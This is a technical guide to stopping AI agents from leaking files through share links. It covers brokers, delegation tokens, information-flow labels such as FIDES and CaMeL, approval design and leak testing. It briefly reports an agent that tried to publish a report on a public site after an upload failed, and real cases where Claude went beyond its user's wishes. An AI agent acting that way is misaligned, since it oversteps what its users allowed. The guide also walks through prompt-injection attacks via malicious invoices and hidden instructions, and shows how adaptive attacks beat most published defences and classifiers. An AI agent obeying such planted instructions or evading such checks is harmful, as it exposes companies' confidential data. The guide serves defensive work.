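Agents also weaken the guarantee of one-time use because they retry. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who approves one transfer of $500. The transfer succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent asks again, receives a fresh single-use token and pays a second time, even though each token was used only once. In 10,152 test runs with uncertain outcomes, agents frequently repeated the same action in this way.

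The same could happen with links. Suppose a mail filter uses up the auditor's link and the agent sends a replacement, then another. The company approved one share but has issued three working links. Xu and colleagues propose counting uses of the approval instead of uses of the token, in a record that survives crashes and restarts.

In one version of this design, the program that carries out the action holds a signed description of what the user approved. In the other, the description stays on a server and the program holds only a reference to it. Both versions prevented repeats equally well, which suggests that giving the agent a reference instead of the token itself does not weaken this protection.

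A network-bound link, like one restricted by the S3 bucket policy described earlier, resists both theft and hijacking as long as the attacker is outside the network. But the auditor is also outside the network, so the link won't work for them either.

### The broker

A broker is a trusted program that holds the real links and credentials and uses them for the agent. The agent sees only a handle such as "file 7". It can write the handle into an email, a public comment or an image address, but an outsider who reads it learns only that file 7 exists.

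This restores the separation that Boebert's example lacked, with the agent handling data and the broker handling capabilities. Some computers do the same in hardware. CHERIoT's *capabilities not identifiers* (2025), a post about a platform for small devices, describes a "sealed" pointer that is the equivalent of a file handle. Any part of a program can pass the pointer around, but only the part with the right permission can unseal and use it.

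For the finance agent, the broker would work as follows:

1. At the start of a run, the broker gives each file in the finance folder a number. It keeps the real addresses and the Microsoft token to itself.
2. The agent asks to read file 7. The broker fetches the spreadsheet, removes any download link from the response and passes on the contents.
3. The agent writes its report with "file 7" where a link should go, and asks the broker to send it to the managers.
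4. The broker checks the managers' addresses against the approved recipients for file 7. It then replaces the handle with a company-only link and sends the email.
5. A manager asks the agent to give the auditor the figures. An employee has already approved the auditor for file 7, so the broker sends a link to that one spreadsheet, which opens after the auditor confirms an emailed code.
6. A malicious invoice tells the agent to send the whole folder to an outside address. The broker finds no approval for that address and refuses.

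Lampson's masking rule required the same arrangement, since the customer, not the confined program, decides what goes into the outgoing channel. How a company should choose the approved recipients is a separate problem, but the broker's list of them must be stored where the agent can't change it.

The agent can defeat this design if it can read the mailbox the broker sends from, because it can find the real link among the sent messages and pass it on. It can also bypass the broker if its shell can reach the Microsoft token. The broker should be ordinary code, because a second language model that reads the invoice to decide whether a request is reasonable could be misled by the same instructions.

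The broker can become a confused deputy too. It has access to every file that any of its agents might need, and it acts on names they supply. If "file 7" meant the same file for everyone, an agent working for a junior employee could ask for a file that only the finance director may see, and the broker would use its own permissions to fetch it. A handle should work only in the session the broker created it for, and the broker should check each request against the permissions of the person the agent is working for.

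Like any program in the middle, the broker adds delay, and everyone has to trust it. Birgisson and colleagues compare three ways for one service to give limited access to another's files. It can fetch the files itself and pass them on, ask the storage service for a new restricted credential, or derive a macaroon from one it already holds. They favour the macaroon for those reasons. With SharePoint and S3, the broker can only fetch the files or ask for a new link. Fetching suits a single spreadsheet, but for a 4 GB folder, a new link avoids sending all the data through the broker.

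Fetching also lets the company revoke access. Miller and colleagues describe a forwarder, an idea from 1974, in which one program gives another access through an intermediary that the first program can switch off. If the auditor's link leads to the broker instead of SharePoint, the company can cut off everyone with a copy by disabling the link at the broker.

The agent also becomes a little less useful. It can't paste a working link into a spreadsheet cell or a chat message unless the broker can replace handles there. Someone has to add that support for each kind of output, and approve new recipients before the agent can share anything with them.

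A broker stops the agent from leaking links but not from leaking text. An agent that has read a file can still copy figures from it into an image address or a web request, so the network controls are still necessary. But limits on the size of outgoing requests are much more useful once the agent has no short token to leak.

| Design | Someone steals the link or token | A hijacked agent names the attacker | An honest guest has no account |
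|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bearer link | The thief gets the file | The attacker gets the file | Works |
| Macaroon with a recipient | Useless without the recipient's login | Blocked only if the company sets the recipient first | Works with any login the company trusts |
| DPoP or mutual TLS | Useless without the key | Not blocked | The guest needs a key or certificate first |
| Login for a named person | Useless without the login | Not blocked if the agent chooses the person | Usually works with an emailed code |
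| One-time link | Blocked only after the recipient has used it | Not blocked | Works, unless a mail filter uses it up |
| Network-bound link | Useless outside the network | Blocked if the attacker is outside the network | Doesn't work |
| Broker | The handle is useless; the link it sends needs its own protection | Blocked unless the attacker is an approved recipient | Works once someone approves the guest |

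No row handles all three cases on its own. A broker that sends links requiring a login comes closest, because the login protects against theft and the approved list protects against hijacking.

### Restricted tokens designed for agents

Several proposals from 2026 apply the idea behind macaroons to agents that hand work to other agents. Each agent in the chain can pass on less access than it received, but never more.

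The most thoroughly measured design is probably the one in *AIP* (Prakash, 2026). A person or company signs the first block of a token, which lists the permitted tools, a spending limit and an expiry time. Each agent that delegates part of the task adds a signed block with tighter limits. Because the blocks use public-key signatures, any service can check the token without being able to forge one, which removes the main limitation of macaroons.

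Prakash built working versions of AIP in two programming languages. In a test with two agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added about 2.4 milliseconds to a task that took 2.7 seconds. It also rejected all 600 attack attempts, 100 each of six kinds, such as altering a token or using an expired one. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six kinds.

None of the six involved an agent misusing access it legitimately had, which Prakash leaves out of scope. AIP would therefore stop a helper agent from turning permission to search into permission to send email, but it would not stop a hijacked finance agent from sharing a file it is allowed to share. A thief can also reuse a copied token until it expires.

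The other proposals have less evidence behind them:

- *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, suggests "delegation capability tokens" based on macaroons or a similar format, as an illustration of what agent protocols could include. Prakash notes that it came with no implementation.
- *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) is a proposal for signed tokens that name the agent, the file or service, and the limits on its use. It would work only if every tool the agent uses also checks the tokens.
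- *HDP* (2026) records which person authorised an agent's action and through which other agents. Its tokens work only in the session they were issued for and last 24 hours by default. The protocol can't detect a hijacked agent that records a false description of what it is doing.

Adoption is likely to be slow, because many tools don't yet check who is calling them. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and none of them required authentication. Draft internet standards for agent identity were also at an early stage in March 2026, and the authorisation section of one read "TODO Security".

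As of December 2026, none of these tokens seems to be in general use for sharing files. A company that wants protection now can build a broker around the login-protected links that SharePoint offers, without waiting for storage providers to accept a new kind of token.

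## Deciding which shares to allow

A broker can refuse to send a file to anyone who isn't on its approved list, but someone has to decide who goes on the list and for which files. A company that never shares files with outsiders can leave the list empty. The finance agent's company has to give its auditor some of the figures, so each request to share needs a decision that takes account of the data, the recipient and who asked.

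Checking the agent's credential isn't enough to decide whether to allow a share, because the agent uses the same token whether it is following a manager's request or instructions in a malicious invoice. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) therefore tells security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent is acting. The model's own judgement isn't reliable enough either. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a Gray Swan test with 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models, in which every model complied with some attacks, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

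### Labelling data by reader and by trust

Information-flow control leaves the decision to ordinary code outside the model. The code attaches two labels to each piece of data the agent handles. One lists who may read the data, and the other records whether it is trusted, meaning that no outsider could have written or changed it.

When the agent combines data, the labels combine too. Someone may read the result only if they may read everything that went into it, and the result is trusted only if all of the inputs were:

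```
readers(x with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
trusted(x with y) = trusted(x) and trusted(y)
```

The symbol ∩ means the people in both sets. Suppose only the managers and the auditor may read the audit spreadsheet, and only the managers and the personnel department may read the payroll file. A summary of both files may go only to the managers.

A model's answer gets the combined labels of all the model's input, because nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced the answer.

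Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe two checks that the code can make before a tool call:

- **Trust check:** the decision to make the call must come from trusted data, and so must any detail that steers it, such as the recipient.
- **Reader check:** everyone who would receive the data must be one of its permitted readers.

### Two requests to the finance agent

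Suppose a manager asks the agent to send the auditor a summary of the audit spreadsheet.

1. The manager's message is trusted. The auditor's address comes from the company's directory, which is trusted too.
2. The agent asks for the spreadsheet. Suppliers wrote some of the text in it, so it is untrusted. The code stores the contents and gives the agent only a name for them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the contents and writes the summary. The summary inherits the spreadsheet's labels.
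4. The agent calls the email tool with the auditor's address and the name of the summary. The decision and the address are trusted. The summary isn't, but it doesn't determine where the email goes. The auditor is a permitted reader, so the code sends it.

Now suppose the agent reads an invoice with hidden instructions to create a public link to the finance folder.

1. The invoice is untrusted. If the agent reads its text directly, every decision the agent makes afterwards is untrusted as well.
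2. The agent follows the instructions and asks SharePoint for an "Anyone" link.
3. The trust check fails, because the agent made the decision after reading the invoice. The reader check fails too, because "anyone" includes people who may not read the folder.

The accidental leak is harder to catch. When the agent chooses an "Anyone" link to help the auditor, no untrusted text has influenced it, so the trust check passes and only the reader check stops the link. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) let a tool send data out if either check passes, reasoning that a release in a trusted context is intentional. Requiring both is safer for share links, because a manager who asks the agent to give one person access rarely means to give it to everyone.

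### Why a link needs the file's label

A share tool returns only a short link, but anyone who receives the link can read the file, so the link has to carry the file's label. If the code instead labels the link as an ordinary reply from SharePoint, trusted and open to all readers, the agent can email it to a stranger and still pass the reader check.

In Costa and colleagues' design, a tool's result inherits the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may have read. But a share tool might just take a file's ID and return a link, without reading the contents. The deployer then has to configure the code to treat the file as data the tool reads, or the link's label will be too permissive.

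An agent can create a link to the payroll file without having opened anything confidential, so checking only what it has read would miss the leak. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it outside in a single call. Their system works out which labels the call would produce and checks them before the tool runs.

An agent should share a folder link only with people who are allowed to read every file in the folder. A single payroll file among 2,000 spreadsheets rules out an auditor who isn't allowed to see payroll data. Someone may add that file after the agent creates the link, so the code should check the label again when the agent sends the link.

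Pre-authenticated download links arrive in the response to an ordinary read, so there is no share call to check. Costa and colleagues' design can label each field of a response separately, so the link's label can list only the people allowed to read the file, even if the file's name has a looser label. A link that requires a named person to log in can also have a looser label, because a copy doesn't open the file for anyone else.

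### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program sets out which tools to call and how data passes between them.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
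3. When the program needs information from an untrusted document, a quarantined model with no tools extracts it. The privileged model doesn't see the result.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy that allows or refuses the call.

Willison had proposed the two models in 2023. Separating them stops a document from adding steps to the plan, but a document can still corrupt the data in a legitimate step. If a manager asks the agent to send the summary to the address in the auditor's latest letter, a forged letter could supply the attacker's address without changing the plan. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from an untrusted letter, so a policy can block its use.

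FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model reads each result before choosing the next step. FIDES hides a result behind a variable name only when showing it would make the conversation's labels more restrictive. The agent can read the variable, but the conversation then takes on the variable's labels, which may block later tool calls.

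FIDES also lets the agent ask a quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether an invoice matches a purchase order. A yes or no carries one bit, too little to hold hidden instructions, so a company might allow the agent to act on it. This makes FIDES more adaptable than CaMeL, where untrusted data can only affect which of the program's existing branches runs.

FIDES guarantees only explicit secrecy, which means that data doesn't flow directly to people its label excludes. The guarantee doesn't cover what an outsider could infer from which tools the agent calls and in what order. The attacks that spell out a token through a choice of web pages rely on that kind of inference. Both systems' guarantees depend on the user, the planning model and the tools being trustworthy and the labels being right. Neither system ensures that the summary is accurate, since a poisoned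 email could still cause the quarantined model to write an empty one.

Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email. They propose passing instructions and untrusted data separately, with the labels attached. On their benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the proposed fix.

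### What the protection costs in completed tasks

Researchers usually test these systems on *AgentDojo* (2024), which has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases set in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that code checks the accounts after each run to see, for example, whether the agent sent a certain email. The office software includes a tool for sharing a file with a named email address, so AgentDojo tests file sharing but not bearer URLs.

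Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with the model GPT-4o. Without a defence, 152 attacks succeeded. With both FIDES and its policies on, none did, after the researchers had removed three that AgentDojo misjudged. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell:

| Setting | No defence | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
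| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

A careful company might choose to block some of the lost tasks anyway. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how a prompt injection works.

CaMeL's reputation for usefulness has suffered in later tests. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credited it with eliminating nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks at "comparable task performance". When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran it on the full benchmark, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own system. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, got a similar result with GPT-4.1:

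| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| CaMeL with its policies on | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| KAIROS, refusing every doubtful action | About the same as KAIROS | 42.7% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% |

Both reruns come from people with a rival system. In Hempel and colleagues' test, nobody could approve an action that a policy had blocked, so CaMeL would probably complete more tasks in an office where someone could.

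KAIROS runs the agent in a virtual machine and checks every file change and network request that leaves it. If the company's policy doesn't clearly allow an action, KAIROS holds it back while the agent keeps working. When more of the consequences are visible, another model or a person decides whether to allow it. Most of KAIROS's advantage comes from this delay. The reviewing model reads untrusted text, so attackers can try to mislead it. When an adaptive attacker rewrote its malicious instructions to get past KAIROS, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% against an agent with no defence. The attacks that got past KAIROS were on tasks where the user had told the agent to act on a document.

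A 2.7% success rate on 629 attacks means about 17 succeeded, and a single public link can expose a whole folder. A company could reduce this risk with a fixed rule against "Anyone" links to private sites, because KAIROS's reviewer can't override a rule that forbids an action. The tests used no such rules.

KAIROS would also have trouble with links that an agent signs itself. It recognises sensitive data by looking for text that the agent received earlier, and a newly computed signature doesn't match any. Keeping signing credentials out of the agent's reach is still necessary.

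Strict labels don't always add much protection. In *SPA* (2026), an agent that plans before it reads untrusted data let through 0.4% of attacks and completed 53.0% of tasks. Adding information-flow control cut successful attacks to zero, but also cut task completion to 29.0%. In *The Same Zero* (2026), a defence with an allowlist of payees let through 0.5% of attacks and completed 79.7% of tasks. An undefended agent let through 4.3% of attacks and completed 86.6% of tasks. The allowlist also blocked a legitimate payment to a user's new landlord, and an allowlist of email recipients would similarly block the first email to a new auditor.

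Browser agents need their own version of these checks, because an agent can publish a page by clicking a share menu. In *SPIDES* (2026), the operator labels the elements of a web page, and the system checks each browser action against those labels. No attack succeeded with any of the five models tested, although the researchers built the benchmark themselves.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that needs no labels and is based partly on Willison's lethal trifecta. Until software can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session: untrustworthy input (A), access to private data or sensitive systems (B), and the ability to change things or communicate externally (C).

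An agent that needs all three shouldn't run without supervision, such as a person approving its actions. The finance agent has all three. The company could restrict C by letting the agent email only the managers and requiring approval for anyone else. It could remove A by having an employee enter the invoice totals, or by using a separate session, with no access to the folder, to extract them as plain numbers. Passing free text between the sessions would undo the separation, because the text could contain hidden instructions.

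The rule is easy to explain, but it treats all private data alike, so sending the auditor one approved spreadsheet counts the same as publishing the payroll file. The rule also depends on recognising every way the agent can communicate, including images in a message to its own user.

The rule doesn't cover accidents, as Meta acknowledges. An agent that reads only trusted files satisfies the rule but could still put the managers' charts in a public repository by mistake.

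### What an approval request has to show

Both labels and the Rule of Two leave some decisions to a person. That person can decide well only if the request shows what the share would do. For the auditor's spreadsheet, it could look like this:

| Detail | What the approver sees |
|---|---|
| File | audit.xlsx, one file, read-only |
| Audience | One named person, who must log in |
| Expiry | 18 December 2026, 17:00 |
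| Exact destination | The auditor's full email address; no images from outside servers |
| Who asked | A manager, in this morning's message |
| Source of the address | The company directory |

For a folder, the request should show the number of files and whether the link will also open files added later. For a chat channel, it should list any guests.

The broker should build the request from the actual tool call. If the agent writes the description, a hijacked agent could call a public link to the finance folder "the audit summary". Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the data's labels and origin, because attackers can't change the labels. Their paper leaves the design of the screen to future work.

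An approval should cover only the exact call shown on the screen. In Kravchenko and colleagues' system, approving one call does not approve the next, so the agent needs a new approval if it changes the recipient or shares the folder instead of the spreadsheet.

Messages to the agent's own user need checking too, as the gap in Copilot Cowork's approvals showed. Checking only the recipient would let these messages through, because the user is allowed to read the file. The code should count the owner of any server the message loads images from as another recipient, or remove the images. Deployers may have to add this check themselves, because FIDES treats replies to the user as harmless by default and KAIROS doesn't hold them back. Kravchenko and colleagues do check these replies as a way for data to leave.

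Deciding which actions need approval is just as important. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, agents can read and edit files in the user's project without asking. They must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, partly because such a write could change the agent's own permissions. These rules would be too loose for the finance agent, because reading a file's details can return a download link, and saving a file in a folder with a public link publishes it.

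### How often people approve without reading

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. While they worked on a coding task, a research vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected it.

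Testers' attention also faded during a session. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An approval step that works in a short demonstration may therefore provide very little protection by the end of a working day.

The testers had less to lose than people working on their own company's files, so real users may be more careful. But a dangerous request to share a spreadsheet with a plausible address would be harder to spot than the obviously dangerous commands in the test. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the comparison, because it was replacing most approval requests with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

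A company can measure how carefully its approvers review proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long they take to approve, how often they reject or edit a proposal, and whether they notice faulty ones the company has planted. If approval is only a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the company's policy specifies.

### Asking less often

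Label checks can limit approval requests to the shares that need them. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals that different agents needed across the AgentDojo tasks each agent completed, averaged over five runs. With o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals. Adding label checks cut this to 32.4, and FIDES cut it to 18.8, with about the same proportion of tasks completed.

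The paper's own agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and tells the model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). With o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the agent that always asked. These counts assume that a person would reject any attack they were asked to approve, which Anthropic's experiment makes doubtful.

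Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document, which makes it trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse it once instead of approving ten actions. Endorsing an invoice is risky, because any hidden instructions in it would also become trusted. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer a similar shortcut for releasing confidential data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. So each share with someone outside the permitted readers still needs its own approval.

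An agent could also ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual requests. The difference suggests that people read the plans, though plans may also contain more to disagree with. The finance agent could show a manager one list of the files and recipients for the whole audit.

Anthropic's classifier replaces most requests for the user's approval. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read. A hijacked agent therefore can't persuade the classifier with its explanations, and hidden instructions in a document don't reach it directly. Anthropic designed the classifier to block actions such as sharing a script through a GitHub gist. In one case at Anthropic, an upload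 to an internal drive failed, and the classifier stopped Claude from publishing the report on a public code-sharing site instead.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond its user's wishes. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A manager's request to "make sure the auditor can see the figures" could easily cause the same mistake, so a fixed rule on who may receive a file is better suited to that case.

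In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues propose studying what influences people's permission decisions and using the results to automate those decisions. Such a system could prevent many interruptions, but if it learned from careless approvals, it would repeat them.

### When nobody is there to approve

The finance agent compiles its report on a schedule, when there may be nobody to answer a request, and it should never treat an unanswered request as approved. When Claude Code runs unattended, it shuts down after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total. That limits how often a hijacked agent can try again, but ending the finance agent's run because of a refused share could leave the managers without a report.

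The broker could instead hold the share for a manager to review and let the agent finish everything else. This works best if the remaining steps don't depend on the share. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, Hempel and colleagues found that tasks retained 90% of their usefulness when the agent continued past one held action, but 62% when it continued past two or more. The broker should show the manager the current version of the file, since someone may have changed it while the share was on hold.

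It is better to find out before the run starts that a task needs approval. CaMeLoT can check a CaMeL program against a rule such as "no outside share without an earlier approval" before the program calls any tools. If any possible path breaks the rule, the planning model gets a description of that path and can revise the program. A manager could then approve the share before an overnight run, instead of finding the next morning that the agent had stopped at the last step.

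The company can approve regular shares in advance, limiting each approval to a named file, a named recipient and an end date. The agent shouldn't be able to extend any of these limits.

### Objections to labelling

Over a long task, strict labels can leave an agent unable to do much. After reading one untrusted email, it may have to stop making consequential calls, and after it combines enough files, there may be nobody who is allowed to read the result. Hiding data in variables helps if the agent can plan without seeing the data. Costa and colleagues judged that the agent needed to see the data before planning in only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, but in about 43% of banking and Slack tasks.

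Kravchenko and colleagues try to let a blocked agent continue its task. The agent can ask for approval of that single call, have a trusted program remove the sensitive parts, or read an untrusted document in a temporary branch that returns only a limited answer. On two benchmarks, one of which they created, the system completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

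Writing the labels and policies is also a lot of work. AgentDojo had no labels, so the FIDES team had to add them, for example by treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. A company could take its first labels from SharePoint's access lists, but if a folder is already open to too many people, the labels will be too permissive as well. Kravchenko and colleagues' approach lets a company add labels gradually. Data from a tool without labels counts as "unknown", and the code has to resolve the label only when the agent tries to use the data in a sensitive call. If the code can't resolve it, it blocks the call. The finance agent's company could begin with the finance folder and the tools that share files or send messages.

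The checks themselves take little time. KAIROS adds about two milliseconds to a file operation or web request. Extra calls to a quarantined model take longer and cost more, and waiting for a person takes longest. Better models reduce some of the loss in completed tasks. When FIDES used the reasoning model o1 with FIDES's policy checks off, it completed only 6.3% fewer tasks than an ordinary agent, so most of the difficulty of working with hidden variables was gone. Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that their restrictions reduced the performance of stronger models less.

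The finance agent probably doesn't need full labelling at first. The broker can allow the weekly report to go to the managers and one spreadsheet to go to the auditor until the audit ends, and ask a person about everything else. Labels become worth the effort when the agent starts combining files that different people are allowed to read. If the broker only checked a list of approved recipients, it would let the auditor receive a summary without detecting that the agent had included payroll figures in it.

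## Testing the controls, detecting links and revoking them

A misspelt condition in an S3 policy or a wrong name on a broker's approved list may cause no error message, so the control appears to work until someone tries to get a file out. A deployer should try this before an attacker does, and should know how to find and revoke a link that gets out anyway.

### A test with marked files

The test needs a copy of the agent's setup, with the same permissions and controls but harmless files.

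1. **Plant marked files.** Put a different made-up phrase in each one, so that a leaked passage can be traced to its file. For the finance agent, include a file the auditor may see and one the auditor may not.
2. **Try every route in the inventory without the model.** Send the tool calls that a hijacked agent would send, from the agent's machine and with its credentials.
3. **Run ordinary tasks.** Include some that tempt the agent to publish something, such as fixing charts that don't display.
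4. **Run the same tasks with hostile instructions** in the invoices and other outside text.
5. **Check from outside.** Collect every address the agent created, received or sent, and try each one on a computer outside the company with no login. Search the public sites the agent can reach for the marked phrases.
6. **Check the work.** Record whether the agent finished each task correctly.
7. **Hold a drill.** Leave one test link active, and time how long the security team takes to find and revoke it.

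The second step gives a yes-or-no answer for each route, regardless of how an attack is worded. Repeated runs matter for controls that depend on a model's judgement or a person's attention.

Some companies plant "canary" files, which contact a server when someone opens them. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) warns that these alerts fail if the thief opens the file offline or a service strips out its active content, as typically happens when a language model reads it. The lack of an alert therefore doesn't prove that a file stayed private. A canary phrase planted in the text survives copying but not paraphrasing.

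Fake passwords are useful too, because no legitimate task needs them. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a prototype that shows the model decoys and keeps the real credentials in a store that only the tools read, so ordinary tool calls still work. It doesn't cover secrets in the arguments of tool calls, where the finance agent would put a link it was emailing, so the tester should search those arguments as well.

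*The Framing Gap* (2026) paired each run on a poisoned web page with a run on a clean one, and counted an attack as successful only if the poisoned run leaked and the clean one didn't. This separates the effect of the attack from the agent's ordinary mistakes. A deployer should also count the leaks in the clean runs, which are accidental.

### Scoring leaks and finished work together

An agent that can't open any files will never leak one. Suppose the company runs 60 hostile tasks on each of three setups, with these invented results:

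| Setup | Runs with a leak | Tasks finished | Tasks finished without a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 9 | 55 | 47 |
| No access to files | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Broker with login-protected links | 0 | 52 | 52 |

The second and third setups have the same number of leaks. The last column separates them, but by that column alone, the setup with no controls looks almost as good as the broker. It is better to reject any setup that leaks, then require the rest to reach a minimum number in the last column. The company should choose that minimum before it sees the results.

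The agent's statement that it has finished isn't enough to show that it did the task. *Cortex* (2026), a report on a system for controlling coding agents, gives no live "secure-and-useful" score because a marker in the transcript can't confirm that the agent did the legitimate task. For the finance agent, a checker can compare the report's totals with the spreadsheets, and a tester playing the auditor can try to open the file.

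How the tester recognises a leak matters just as much. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored attacks that translate harmful requests into less common languages. The success rate was 96.0% when they counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when another model judged the answers. In a sample of 50 answers from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. Testers can avoid most of this uncertainty by opening a link from outside.

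### How much a clean test proves

A few trials can show that an attack is dangerous. PromptArmor's five successes in five trials are an example. If the true success rate is *p*, setting *p*⁵ equal to 5% gives the lower limit with 95% one-sided confidence:

*p* = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 55%

Showing that attacks are rare takes many more trials. If 60 runs produce no leak, the upper limit comes from (1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05:

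*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of clean runs.

| Runs without a leak | Highest leak rate still compatible, at 95% one-sided confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If a run leaks and the company fixes the cause, the count has to start again, because the earlier runs tested a different setup.

A rate of 4.9% may sound tolerable, but an attacker can try again. As Nguyen and colleagues note, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent attempts is

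1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts. If the attack works 4.9% of the time, sending one malicious invoice a week for a year has about a 93% chance of causing at least one leak.

These formulas assume independent trials with the same success rate. Sixty trials with one malicious invoice measure the success rate for that invoice fairly well but show little about others. *Cortex* warns that correlated attempts and varied cases make this kind of interval less reliable.

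The deployer should also report each route and each kind of attack separately, because an average can hide one that always works. *The Framing Gap* tried ten kinds of attack on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, with 20 trials each. Nine kinds never worked and the tenth worked every time, so the overall success rate was only 10%.

### Attackers who adapt

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks usually makes it look better than it is, because a real attacker can change whatever fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. For most of the 12, attacks had success rates near zero in the original evaluations.

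Two of the defences were designed to keep the model focused on its user's request, one by marking which text to trust and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that kept revising its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. People in a red-teaming competition also found 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on the other.

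The choice of fixed attack also makes a large difference. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), one standard template worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.5% of cases and another in 23.6%. The second template did slightly worse than the first on GPT-5 nano, so a deployer can't pick one strong template and use it for every model. The paper's attacks generated with reinforcement learning beat the best template on all four models compared.

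A company can give a skilled tester a full description of its controls and a few days to get a marked file out. The tester should be free to combine routes, for example by having the agent copy a file to a less protected site and share it from there. *Cortex* counts an adaptive attack like this as one trial, however many revisions it takes. A failed attack is useful information, but the company can't estimate a leak rate from it alone.

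Controls that work even when the model follows the attacker's instructions are easier to trust, and the second step of the test checks them directly. They still need retesting whenever the agent gets a new tool or its permissions change.

### What the logs record

| Link | Record of its creation | Record of its use |
|---|---|---|
| SharePoint "Anyone" link | `AnonymousLinkCreated` | `AnonymousLinkUsed`, with no signed-in visitor to name |
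| SharePoint "Specific people" link | `SecureLinkCreated` and `AddedToSecureLink`, which names the recipient | `FileAccessed` |
| Google Drive link open to anyone | A change in the file's visibility | Views and downloads by an anonymous user |
| S3 presigned URL | None | A download request, if the company has turned on data logging |
| Azure signed link | None for the signing itself | A `GetBlob` request with the identity type `SAS`, if the company collects storage logs |

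Microsoft's list of sharing events has no entry for pre-authenticated download links. A tester should use one and see what appears in the log.

Microsoft 365 also records a general event called `SharingSet`, which needs filtering. Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Report Who Shared What File From SharePoint Online Sites* (2025) excludes events from background programs, such as one that shares a meeting recording with the people who attended. If the finance agent has its own account and no permission to create "Anyone" links, a single `AnonymousLinkCreated` event from that account justifies an alert. If the agent uses an employee's account, the security team also has to work out whether the employee or the agent made the link.

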